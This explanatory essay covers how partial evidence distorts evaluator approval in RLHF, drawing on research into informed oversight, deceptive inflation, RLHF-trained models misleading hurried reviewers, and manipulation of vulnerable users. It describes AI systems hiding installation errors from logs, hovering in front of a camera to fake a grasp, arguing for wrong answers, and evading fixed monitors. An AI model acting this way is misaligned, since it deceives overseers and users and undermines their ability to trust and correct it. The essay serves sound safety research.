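# How the Evidence Evaluators Inspect Shapes the Meaning of Their Approval of AI Outputs

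## What does an evaluator's approval tell us?

Developers use evaluators' verdicts on AI outputs to train and check AI systems. An evaluator, who may be a person or another AI model, approves an answer, a summary or a program, scores it, or picks it over an alternative. Developers then train the system to produce more of what evaluators liked, and they and their customers also rely on these verdicts when deciding whether to use a particular output. Approval only records how an evaluator reacted to what they had looked at by then, though people tend to treat it as a measurement of quality.

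A small programming job shows how approval can depend on what the evaluator inspects. A shop's spreadsheet lists many customers more than once, and the owner asks an AI system for a program that keeps only each customer's most recent record. The system writes twenty tidy lines of code with one fault. The spreadsheet stores dates as text with the day first, and the program compares them character by character. It therefore ranks 31/01/2025 after 02/12/2025 and discards the December record. Evaluators will probably approve the program if they only read it, but probably not if they run it on the spreadsheet and look up a few customers.

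### From verdicts to a reward model

Approval is a yes or a no. A rating puts a number on a single output. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10 and counts yes-or-no feedback as a rating with two values. In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator says which of two outputs is better or calls a tie. Researchers favour comparisons partly because they assume people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. Evaluators can also demonstrate the right behaviour, though *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) repeats a common complaint that demonstrations are slow and difficult to provide.

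Training produces far more outputs than any team of evaluators could judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, on a limited number of evaluators' verdicts. The reward model then scores outputs in the evaluators' place, and the system being trained learns to produce outputs that score highly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude among the models whose developers have used RLHF or a variant of it.

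*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could work at scale. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair, they chose the better clip, called the two equally good, or said they could not compare them. The researchers left the pairs that contractors could not compare out of the data. Answers took three to five seconds on average.

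To turn such choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write $r(A)$ for the value that the reward model assigns to output $A$. The probability that an evaluator prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is a logistic function of the difference in value. Two outputs of equal value give 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting $r$ to make the evaluators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all comparisons.

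The formula has no term for what the evaluator saw. Researchers model evaluators' mistakes as noise. Many multiply the values by a "rationality" parameter $\beta$. A low $\beta$ moves every choice closer to a coin flip, with the strongest effect on pairs of similar value. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models a choice as depending only on reward and $\beta$. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, however much the two clips differ in value.

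A fault that evaluators cannot see biases their judgments, and unlike noise, this bias does not average out. Suppose (the figures are invented) that people who only read code compare the faulty customer program with a correct but more cluttered one, and 70% of them prefer the faulty program. The best fit puts the faulty program ahead by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 units. Ten thousand more comparisons from similar readers would make that estimate more precise, but it would still put the faulty program ahead. Later researchers have formally worked out what a system learns from such partial observations.

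### Existing, available, inspected, understood

"The evaluator had the evidence" can mean several things that are easily confused. In the customer task, the evidence that *exists* includes the code, the spreadsheet, the result of running one on the other, and anything the system came across while it worked, such as the format of the dates. The evidence *available* to the evaluator is the part somebody has given them access to. The review page might show the code and a link to the spreadsheet but offer no way to run anything. If the evaluator reads the code but never clicks the link, they have *inspected* only some of the available evidence. Another evaluator might open the program's output, see a customer's record dated 31/01/2025, and fail to realise that a December record is missing, in which case they have inspected the decisive evidence without *understanding* it.

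The distinction matters because each gap needs a different fix. If evaluators can't get the spreadsheet, the developer can attach it. If they have it but don't open it, the developer has to look at their time, pay and instructions. If they open it but miss the point, they need an explanation, more skill or a colleague's help. A data sheet recording that evaluators "had access to test results" shows only that the results were available, not that anyone read or understood them.

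Lang and Forré make part of this distinction in their mathematical account of feedback. An evaluator may not have access to all of a system's behaviour, or may see all of it but lack the capacity to judge it. Their example of missing capacity is an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, where the reader can see every line and still can't tell whether the proof is correct.

Developers want an informed judgement, the verdict that the same evaluator would give after examining and understanding all the relevant evidence. With an informed judgement, the shop owner would reject the program, because she wants the newest records and it would not give them to her. She approved it after a glance because she had the same wishes but a false belief about what the program does.

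### How much one approval is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect once we know how often an evaluator approves good and bad outputs. All the numbers that follow are invented, though experimenters have measured what running code does to real verdicts. Suppose that 70% of the programs a system writes are correct. An evaluator who only reads the code approves 90% of the correct programs and 60% of the incorrect ones. An evaluator who runs the code approves 95% and 10%. For the reader,

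$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.70 \times 0.90}{0.70 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.60} = \frac{0.63}{0.81} \approx 78\%$$

The same sum for the evaluator who runs the code is $0.665 / 0.695$, or about 96%.

| | Reads only | Runs the program |
|---|---|---|
| Approves correct programs | 90% | 95% |
| Approves incorrect programs | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that an approved program is correct | 78% | 96% |
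| Chance that a rejected program is incorrect | 63% | 89% |

An approval based on reading raises the chance of correctness from 70% to 78%, a small gain for a verdict that may have taken several minutes. Nearly all the advantage of running the program comes from approving fewer incorrect programs (the second row). If an evaluator approved 95% of correct programs but still approved 60% of incorrect ones, an approval would raise the chance only to 79%. The value of an approval therefore depends mostly on the evaluator's ability to withhold it from bad work, and missing evidence takes away that ability.

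If half the verdicts in a dataset come from people who only read the code and half from people who ran it, and nobody recorded which, an approved program has an 86% chance of being correct. That figure is too high for programs approved by readers and too low for those approved after a run. The chance also depends on how often the system writes correct programs. On harder tasks, where only 30% of programs are correct, a program approved by a reader has a 39% chance of being correct, while one approved after a run still has an 80% chance.

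A stricter reader can catch only faults that show in the code, and the date fault barely does. Strictness would also mean rejecting more correct programs. A reader who approved only 40% of correct programs and 5% of incorrect ones would match the roughly 95% that running the programs gives, but would reject most of the correct ones.

These approval rates also change during training. A system rewarded for readers' approval has no incentive to avoid the faults that readers miss. If training shifts the system towards these faults until readers approve 90% of incorrect programs too, their approval carries no information, and the chance that an approved program is correct falls back to the initial 70%.

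### The robot hand

Something close to this happened in early work on learning from comparisons, when developers trained a simulated robot to grasp objects and evaluators judged it from video. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the robot instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp. Lang and Forré, who retell the case with a ball as the object, stress that some evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball. Those evaluators gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

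The evaluators were right to prefer grasping, and they may well have watched every frame. But the video didn't show depth, so a hand in front of the ball could look the same as a hand around it. Training strengthened whatever behavior earned approval, including hovering in front of the ball, so the robot need not have been trying to fool anyone.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The developers changed the evidence and kept the learning method. This worked because they had noticed the trick and knew which cue was missing. In the same project, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took less than an hour of an evaluator's time. In that case, the video showed almost everything that makes a backflip good.

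### The informed oversight problem

Paul Christiano, who was lead author on the comparison experiments, had already described the general difficulty in 2016, calling it informed oversight. An overseer's rewards give an agent the right incentive only if the overseer knows what the agent knows about the actions being rewarded.

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, puts this formally. Agent A produces an output $y$, and overseer B, whose real aims are given by a utility function $U$, pays a reward $B(y)$. Maximising the reward coincides with maximising $U$, from A's point of view, if $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to A. "Efficient" here means that A has no information from which to predict that the estimate errs in one direction. Writing $E_A$ for an expectation given everything A knows, the condition is $E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)]$ for every output A might choose. Where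 A can identify an output that B overvalues, the reward favours that output beyond its merits.

The condition is much stricter than being right on average. If an evaluator who has only read the code reports a 78% chance of correctness for each program they approve, and 78% of those programs are correct, the evaluator is perfectly calibrated across them. The system may still have information about which ones are wrong. If it opened the spreadsheet and processed the dates, it has evidence about this program that the evaluator lacks, even though the evaluator is calibrated.

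Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) restates the principle as two requirements: overseers know everything the AI "knew" when it produced its output, and they always endorse outputs correctly. The first requirement covers rules of thumb that training has built into the system and that the system could not report, much as a person can have biases they are unaware of. It does not cover harms the system had no knowledge of. If a clerk typed some of the shop's dates wrongly and nothing in the system reflects that, an overseer can meet the standard and still approve a bad result. An informed judgement is a higher standard because it takes in all the relevant evidence, including evidence the system lacked.

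An overseer can be more intelligent than the system it judges and still fail to meet the condition. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with plagiarism. A system trained to write novels could be much less intelligent than its judge and still copy an existing novel, using a simple rewriting scheme to hide the copying from a text search. The judge would see the copying at once if they compared the two books, but they might have to search a whole library to find the original, which the system already has. General ability would help the judge understand the evidence, but not identify which book to check.

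Sometimes even a complete inspection of the output would not help. jessicat imagines an agent that solves a Sudoku and hands over only part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the overseer's solutions disagree with that part, so they don't show whether it belongs to some other valid solution. The evidence that would show this is in the agent's working.

One proposed fix is therefore to show the overseer the agent's working. Another, which Taylor and colleagues credit to Christiano, is to train the agent to attach a report to each action, such as a list of the books a novel draws on. The agent would need a reason to make the report informative even when it lowers the agent's score, and it is unclear what form of report would reveal an offence that nobody had thought of.

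In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders suggests that the overseer examine a few books at random and, on finding plagiarism, impose a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detecting it. If a check has one chance in a thousand of exposing the copying, and undetected copying gains the agent one point, any penalty above 999 points makes copying lose points on average. This works only if the agent models the penalty correctly and the check has some chance of success. Saunders also notes that, as a side effect, an agent trying to avoid accidental resemblance would rather write about an obscure blog post than about Shakespeare.

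All of this can do harm even when the evaluator and the AI share the same aims. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models a non-technical chief executive and a coding agent that share the same reward. The agent has read the codebase and found that its proposed change to the login system will expose a hidden bug. The executive can't see this and puts the chance of a harmful proposal at 30%. With illustrative payoffs of +430 for a sound change and −840 for a harmful one, she expects $0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = +49$ from going ahead, so she trusts the proposal. She would trust it whether or not the bug existed, so her trust leaves the risk at 30%.

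The agent in this model can only proceed or ask for oversight, which carries a penalty. The evaluator would trust the proposal even if asked, so the agent gains nothing by asking. It proceeds, and the harmful change goes in. The failure disappears if she takes a request for oversight as a sign that the agent has found a problem. She then stops the change, even though she still can't read the code.

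## What does a system learn from approval based on partial evidence?

The simulated robot hand learned to hover because its evaluators couldn't tell hovering from grasping. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled such cases mathematically and worked out what RLHF teaches a system when evaluators see only part of what it does.

### The model

A system moves through a series of states. In a software installation, one state might be "drivers installed" and another "installation failed, error message hidden". Each state $s_t$ has a reward $R(s_t)$, the value the evaluator would put on it if they knew about it. The return of a whole sequence $s = (s_0, \dots, s_T)$ is the sum

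$$G(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later states count for less. (The examples below set it to 1.) The system's policy $\pi$, its rule for choosing actions, makes some sequences more likely than others. The true value of the policy, $J(\pi)$, is the average return of the sequences it produces.

The system sees every state. The evaluator sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and two different sequences can leave the same log. From the log the evaluator forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, the probability that the sequence $s'$ is what took place. The belief may be sensible or foolish, since the model only requires its probabilities to sum to one. The evaluator then values what they saw at the average return under that belief:

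$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Sequences that leave the same log get the same $G_{\text{obs}}$, however much their true returns differ.

When the evaluator compares $s$ with another sequence $u$, Lang and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry formula, with the rationality parameter $\beta$, but put $G_{\text{obs}}$ where the true value used to stand. Ordinary RLHF takes these choices as coming from someone who saw everything. It looks for a score $\tilde{G}$ that explains them by the same formula. Taking the log-odds of each choice undoes the logistic function:

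$$\tilde{G}(s) - \tilde{G}(u) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{P(s \succ u)}{P(u \succ s)} = G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(u)$$

With unlimited comparisons, the learned score is therefore $G_{\text{obs}}$ plus a constant, and the constant doesn't change which behaviour scores best. Reinforcement learning then maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the system's behaviour, which is how good that behaviour looks. The derivation assumes deterministic observations, meaning that a given sequence always leaves the same log. It holds even if the evaluator is careful and has good values.

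Removing the reward model doesn't solve this problem. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, fits the system directly to the comparisons, but Lang and colleagues show that it still implicitly maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can err in two directions. The overestimation error of a sequence is $E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s))$, and the underestimation error is $E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$. At most one of them is above zero for any sequence, so $E^+ - E^-$ is just the gap between appearance and value. Averaged over everything a policy does, with a bar for the average, this gives

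$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if evaluators overestimate it more than they overestimate the reference and it looks better than the reference. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. A policy shows *overjustification* if evaluators underestimate it less than they underestimate the reference but its true value is lower. The system gives the evaluator a more accurate picture, but loses more value in doing so than the evaluator would have accepted. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could cover last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest discussing what to do next, but instead uses the full hour to show how much work there was.

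Their Theorem 4.5 connects these failures to training. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy with the highest true value and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ a policy that looks best, the kind RLHF selects. If observations are deterministic, $\pi^*$ is not among the best-looking policies, and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ does not have the highest true value, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

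The proof is bookkeeping. Since $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ and is worse, its gap between appearance and value must be larger. Writing both gaps in terms of the errors gives

$$\big[\bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar{E}^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar{E}^-(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] > 0$$

so at least one bracket is positive. If it's the first, evaluators overestimate $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ more, and because it also looks better, that is deceptive inflation. If it's the second, they underestimate it less, and because it is also worse, that is overjustification.

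Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as a minimum size for the evaluator's error in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A policy that is three units worse than the best one can look best only if the error raises its score by at least three units relative to the best policy's score.

Training on partial evidence does not have to go wrong. If the policy that looks best to evaluators is also the best one, RLHF will produce it, even if evaluators overestimate how good it is.

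### When hiding errors pays

In the first installation example, a system has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, software for running computations on an Nvidia graphics chip. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA another 10, while a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The system can also add a few characters to its command that discard error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log but a success still appears. A hidden failure subtracts $5 + r$, where $r$ is an added penalty because the evaluator would dislike it more than an open one.

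Suppose the log reports the drivers and nothing about CUDA. Perhaps the system stopped there, for a return of 1, or perhaps CUDA failed and the system hid it, for a return of $-4 - r$. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability of $p_{\text{hide}}$, the silent log looks worth $1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r)$. A log with an open failure is worth $-4$. After a failure, silence therefore looks better than honesty whenever

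$$p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With $r = 1$ the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%, so an evaluator needn't be especially gullible to reward hiding. One who thinks four in five of these silent logs conceal a failure still scores them at $-3.8$, slightly above an open failure.

The table gives the values for $r = 1$, an installation that works half the time, and an evaluator who thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure.

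| After installing the drivers | True value | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF picks the last row. The evaluator overestimates it by 1.5, against zero for the honest installation, so this is deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious evaluator, with $p_{\text{hide}}$ above 5/6, gets the honest installation, which is the best policy only if CUDA is worth attempting. With these rewards, that requires it to succeed more than a third of the time. Suppose it succeeds one time in ten and the evaluator gives hidden failure a 90% chance. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a true value of 1, but the evaluator sees no CUDA output in the log, suspects a hidden failure, and values the result at $-4.4$. An attempt with errors logged has an expected value of $-2.5$, and the evaluator values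 it correctly. RLHF therefore leads to overjustification, in which the system attempts an installation that will probably fail because the evaluator rates a logged failure above a log with no CUDA output.

### When needless logs pay

The second example reverses the logging. The system installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer prints something only when it fails. With a "verbose" option, it also prints a long record when it succeeds, which the evaluator would rather not look at. Counting only what happens after Python is installed, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success $5 - r$, a failure $-1$, and skipping NumPy 0.

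A log that doesn't mention NumPy could now mean a quiet success or no attempt. If $p_{\text{default}}$ is the probability the evaluator gives to a quiet success, the evaluator values such a log at $5\,p_{\text{default}}$. The table again assumes $r = 1$ and an installation that works half the time.

| After installing Python | True value | Looks to a suspicious evaluator ($p_{\text{default}} = 0.1$) | Looks to a trusting evaluator ($p_{\text{default}} = 0.9$) |
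|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The quiet installation is best. RLHF selects the verbose log when the evaluator is suspicious, which loses half a unit of real value to show that the work was done. With a trusting evaluator, it selects skipping NumPy and getting credit for installing it. The selected behavior changes at $p_{\text{default}} = \frac{1}{5}\big(p(6 - r) - 1\big)$, which is 0.3 here, where $p$ is the chance that the installation works.

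The system doesn't learn to choose the quiet installation at any level of evaluator trust. A successful quiet installation leaves the same log as skipping, and a failed one leaves an error, so skipping always looks better. The two failures can also occur together, as they do with skipping. The trusting evaluator overestimates skipping by 4.5, and skipping avoids the small underestimation (0.25 on average) that the quiet installation would receive, even though skipping is worth less.

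Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator, for a range of penalties and beliefs. In the CUDA example, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it matched the prediction in all but four settings. Both environments have only a few states, so the experiments confirm the arithmetic but do not measure how often such failures occur in practice.

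### The evaluator who knows the policy

The evaluator in the NumPy example goes wrong by holding the same belief about silence whatever the system does. If the system always installs quietly, silence means success, and $p_{\text{default}}$ should be 1. If the system always skips the installation, $p_{\text{default}}$ should be 0. With those beliefs, the evaluator would value the quiet installation at 2 and skipping at 0, which are their true values.

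Lang and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the evaluator knows the system's policy and how the environment responds to it, and updates on each observation by Bayes' rule, then $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi)$ for every policy. The evaluator will still misjudge individual sequences, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel, because the average of a correct conditional expectation over all observations is the overall expectation.

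Nobody can evaluate like this, because the evaluator would need to know the exact probability of everything a neural network might do and relearn it after every training update. Someone who knew that could calculate the policy's expected return without reading the log. Real evaluators more likely judge each output using the same general impression of such systems, while training pushes the system towards whatever that impression leads them to overrate.

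Evaluators can't always compensate for missing evidence by changing their verdicts. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a system can take action A, B or C. The results of B and C normally look identical to the evaluator, but C, the best action, occasionally produces the result of A instead. If the learned score is higher for results that look like B's, the system picks B, which produces them every time. If the score is higher for A's result, the system picks A. No set of verdicts can make C score higher than both. A learning algorithm that is given the evaluator's beliefs can sometimes correct for the missing evidence, but ordinary RLHF doesn't use this information.

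The model makes evaluation easier than it is in practice in some respects. It assumes that evaluators calculate an average return over every sequence that fits the log, whereas real people form rough beliefs about a few features that matter to them. It also leaves out systems that report on their own work, for instance by telling the evaluator that an installation succeeded. Lang and colleagues expect practical problems to be at least as bad as those they derive.

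### A test with people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in language models whose outputs were judged by people with little time. The models were small (about seven billion parameters) and are now several generations old.

In the first task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage but had only three minutes to judge the answer. The passage was about 5,000 tokens long (perhaps 3,700 words), so few people could have read it all in that time. In the second task, a model wrote a program for a competition-style problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge the program and could run it on their own test cases. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions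 and compared verdicts on the model's output before and after RLHF, without telling evaluators which version they were judging.

The training rewards stood in for hurried evaluators. For question answering, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers. For programming, they found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). In Lang and colleagues' terms, a program that fails only on hard inputs gives an evaluator who runs only simple tests the same observation as a correct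 program.

| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares them on the same questions. In the first column, evaluators ended up performing worse than chance.

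The evaluators' effort didn't drop after RLHF, but the outputs they were judging changed. They used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions, and on programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. After RLHF, the question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so evaluators relied more on their own few tests, all of which a wrong program could pass. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

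Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, using the answer key and the full test sets. Correctness rose, and when the models were wrong, they misled evaluators far less. The problem therefore seems to have come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The study was limited to two tasks, evaluators of broadly similar skill, and the correctness of outputs.

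### What later work changed

The question-answering half of the study is now much weaker evidence than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and found that neither reward model received the passage during training. The model being trained received only the start of the passage, which in roughly 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have detected it if it had.

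Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rises while accuracy falls. They then gave the model and the general reward model the whole story, switched to a newer base model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern didn't return. The missing text thus explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't fully explain the misleading behaviour, which disappeared when only the model and prompts changed.

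Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. That is a fair reason to withhold the passage from the grader, though their paper didn't mention the choice. It is a weaker reason to withhold it from the system. Unlike in the usual information asymmetry, neither side had the full passage during training, and the system learned to bluff. The resulting arguments still fooled people who had the passage, but we can infer little from the size of the effect about a system that could have read the text.

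The programming result is more reliable, though Chandna and colleagues found that training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped program length, which may itself have encouraged dense code. They didn't retrain the programming model or repeat either study with human evaluators.

They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll had helped to demonstrate this earlier, using feedback from simulated users rather than hired evaluators. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on these users' approval, and the models reliably learned manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who spot-checked a few ordinary conversations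 would probably have found nothing wrong.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether training also makes a system sensitive to what its grader wants, by comparing an earlier and a later version of a model trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers led each version to believe either that its grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The earlier version broke an explicit promise 40% of the time under the first belief and 24% under the second. The gap was much wider for the later version, whose rate fell to 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying logs, showed the same pattern. The experiment varied what the grader wanted, not what it could see, so it supports the theory only indirectly. Lang and colleagues' result can occur even if the system never thinks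 about its grader, because selecting for approval is enough to produce it.

Li and colleagues apply the theory to language-model agents that search the web or shop online, where evaluators often judge the final outcome without checking the steps behind it. They trained a second model, the monitor, to read the agent's full record and point out deception. A verifier checked each accusation before the agent lost any reward. Success without deception rose by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task compared with the strongest alternative method. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent. Some of the alternatives also used monitors, so access to more evidence can't explain all of the improvement. Li and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to fixed monitors, which a stronger agent can learn to evade.

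## What changes when evaluators run the code?

To find the date fault in the shop's customer program by reading, an evaluator has to notice that the dates are text, remember that computers compare text from the left, and think of two dates that come out in the wrong order. An evaluator who runs the program can skip that reasoning. They look up a customer with records from January and December 2025 and see that the program kept the January one, even if they don't know why. But running code takes time and set-up, so reviewers often only read it.

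### Judging by eye

*SCCGBench* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can judge code by looking at it. The benchmark covers programs that call a web service, for instance to fetch the weather. Each program must send the right type of request to the right server (the host) and the right path on that server (the endpoint). The researchers ran each program with fake networking libraries, which recorded the request and returned a placeholder reply. A program scored a hit if the host, endpoint and request type all matched the intended service.

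Six models wrote programs from a short description of what the user wanted. The five larger ones produced almost perfect syntax and built a complete request 80–92% of the time, but none scored a hit on more than 3.8% of tasks. When asked for the current weather, one model called a well-known public weather service instead of the required one. The descriptions left out the service's address, so the models often had to guess it. When the researchers supplied the right documentation, the four models they retested scored hits on 76–91% of tasks.

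Two annotators then judged 100 of these programs without seeing the automatic scores. Asked whether each program could run successfully, they agreed closely with each other, but their answers matched the machine result only 55% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side answers yes. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.05, which implies that chance would have produced about 53% agreement. The annotators did barely better than chance, and they tended to err by thinking that programs would work.

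Some of this gap may come from the question the annotators were asked. A program that calls the wrong weather service might still run without errors, but the benchmark's main measure would count it as a failure. When the annotators judged the host, endpoint and request type separately, their combined answers matched the automated result with a kappa of 0.90. Anyone who knows the correct address can see those details in the code, so reading it was far more reliable when the question was narrower.

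Evaluators who rely on the same cue will agree whether or not the cue is any good, so their agreement doesn't show that their verdicts are sound, though developers often treat it as a sign that they are. Suppose (with invented figures) that half of all programs work, and that two evaluators approve whatever looks complete, which includes 90% of the working programs and 80% of the broken ones. They agree on every program but are right about only 55% of them. Adding a third evaluator with the same habit would make the verdicts look more reliable but leave their accuracy at 55%.

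Agreement between annotators doesn't show that they are wrong, either. On error handling, the two annotators had a kappa of 0.88 with each other and 0.32 with the automatic check. The check only looked for certain safeguards in the code, and the annotators may have judged those safeguards better than it did, so Wang and colleagues give that measure less weight.

### Judging after a run

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public website where people compare programs after running them. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the site runs both programs in isolated environments. The user can interact with the resulting web page or game, edit the code and try again. They then vote for one program, call a tie, or call both bad. The site shows the results only when both are ready, so that a faster model doesn't win votes for speed.

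Over five months, the researchers gathered 14,123 conversations with ten models. Most participants were unpaid visitors, and 15 volunteer experts contributed additional conversations. The researchers kept 4,731 votes, all from conversations with at least two exchanges in which code had run.

That filter suits a ranking of models, but it leaves no group of people who only read the code for comparison. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to run the code or not, and those who run it may be more skilled or may bring tasks that are easier to test. So we can't tell from the votes how much running a program changes a person's mind.

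The researchers gave 15 AI judges the users' requests and the final pair of answers, once with the code alone and once with logs, screenshots or plots from running it. Each judge picked a winner or a tie. Accuracy is the share of choices that matched the user's vote, with "both bad" counted as a tie.

| AI judge | Code only | With execution results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
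| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges became more accurate with the extra evidence from running the code. The two InternVL3 models became less accurate overall. They may have had trouble with the screenshots, since both improved on algorithmic problems, where a run is more likely to print text than to draw a page.

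These models are now well out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. The measure of accuracy also favours execution, because the voters had seen the programs run. A judge with screenshots shares more of their evidence, so it would agree with them more often even if they all missed the same hidden fault. However, seeing only the opening screenshots may have lowered the judges' accuracy, since voters could use the programs.

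Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used 310 competition problems from APPS, a collection of programming tasks with tests. They paired each problem's reference solution with a GPT-4 program that failed the tests, and asked AI judges which was better. Without tools, the judges chose the correct program only 26–42% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

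The researchers then let an AI system run code before judging. It first decided whether running code would help, then passed each program to a tool that could write tests, run them and draw a conclusion. A model that was given those conclusions made the final choice. A judge based on GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 31% to 71%, and a stronger judge that used a widely adopted set of judging instructions rose from 38% to 72%.

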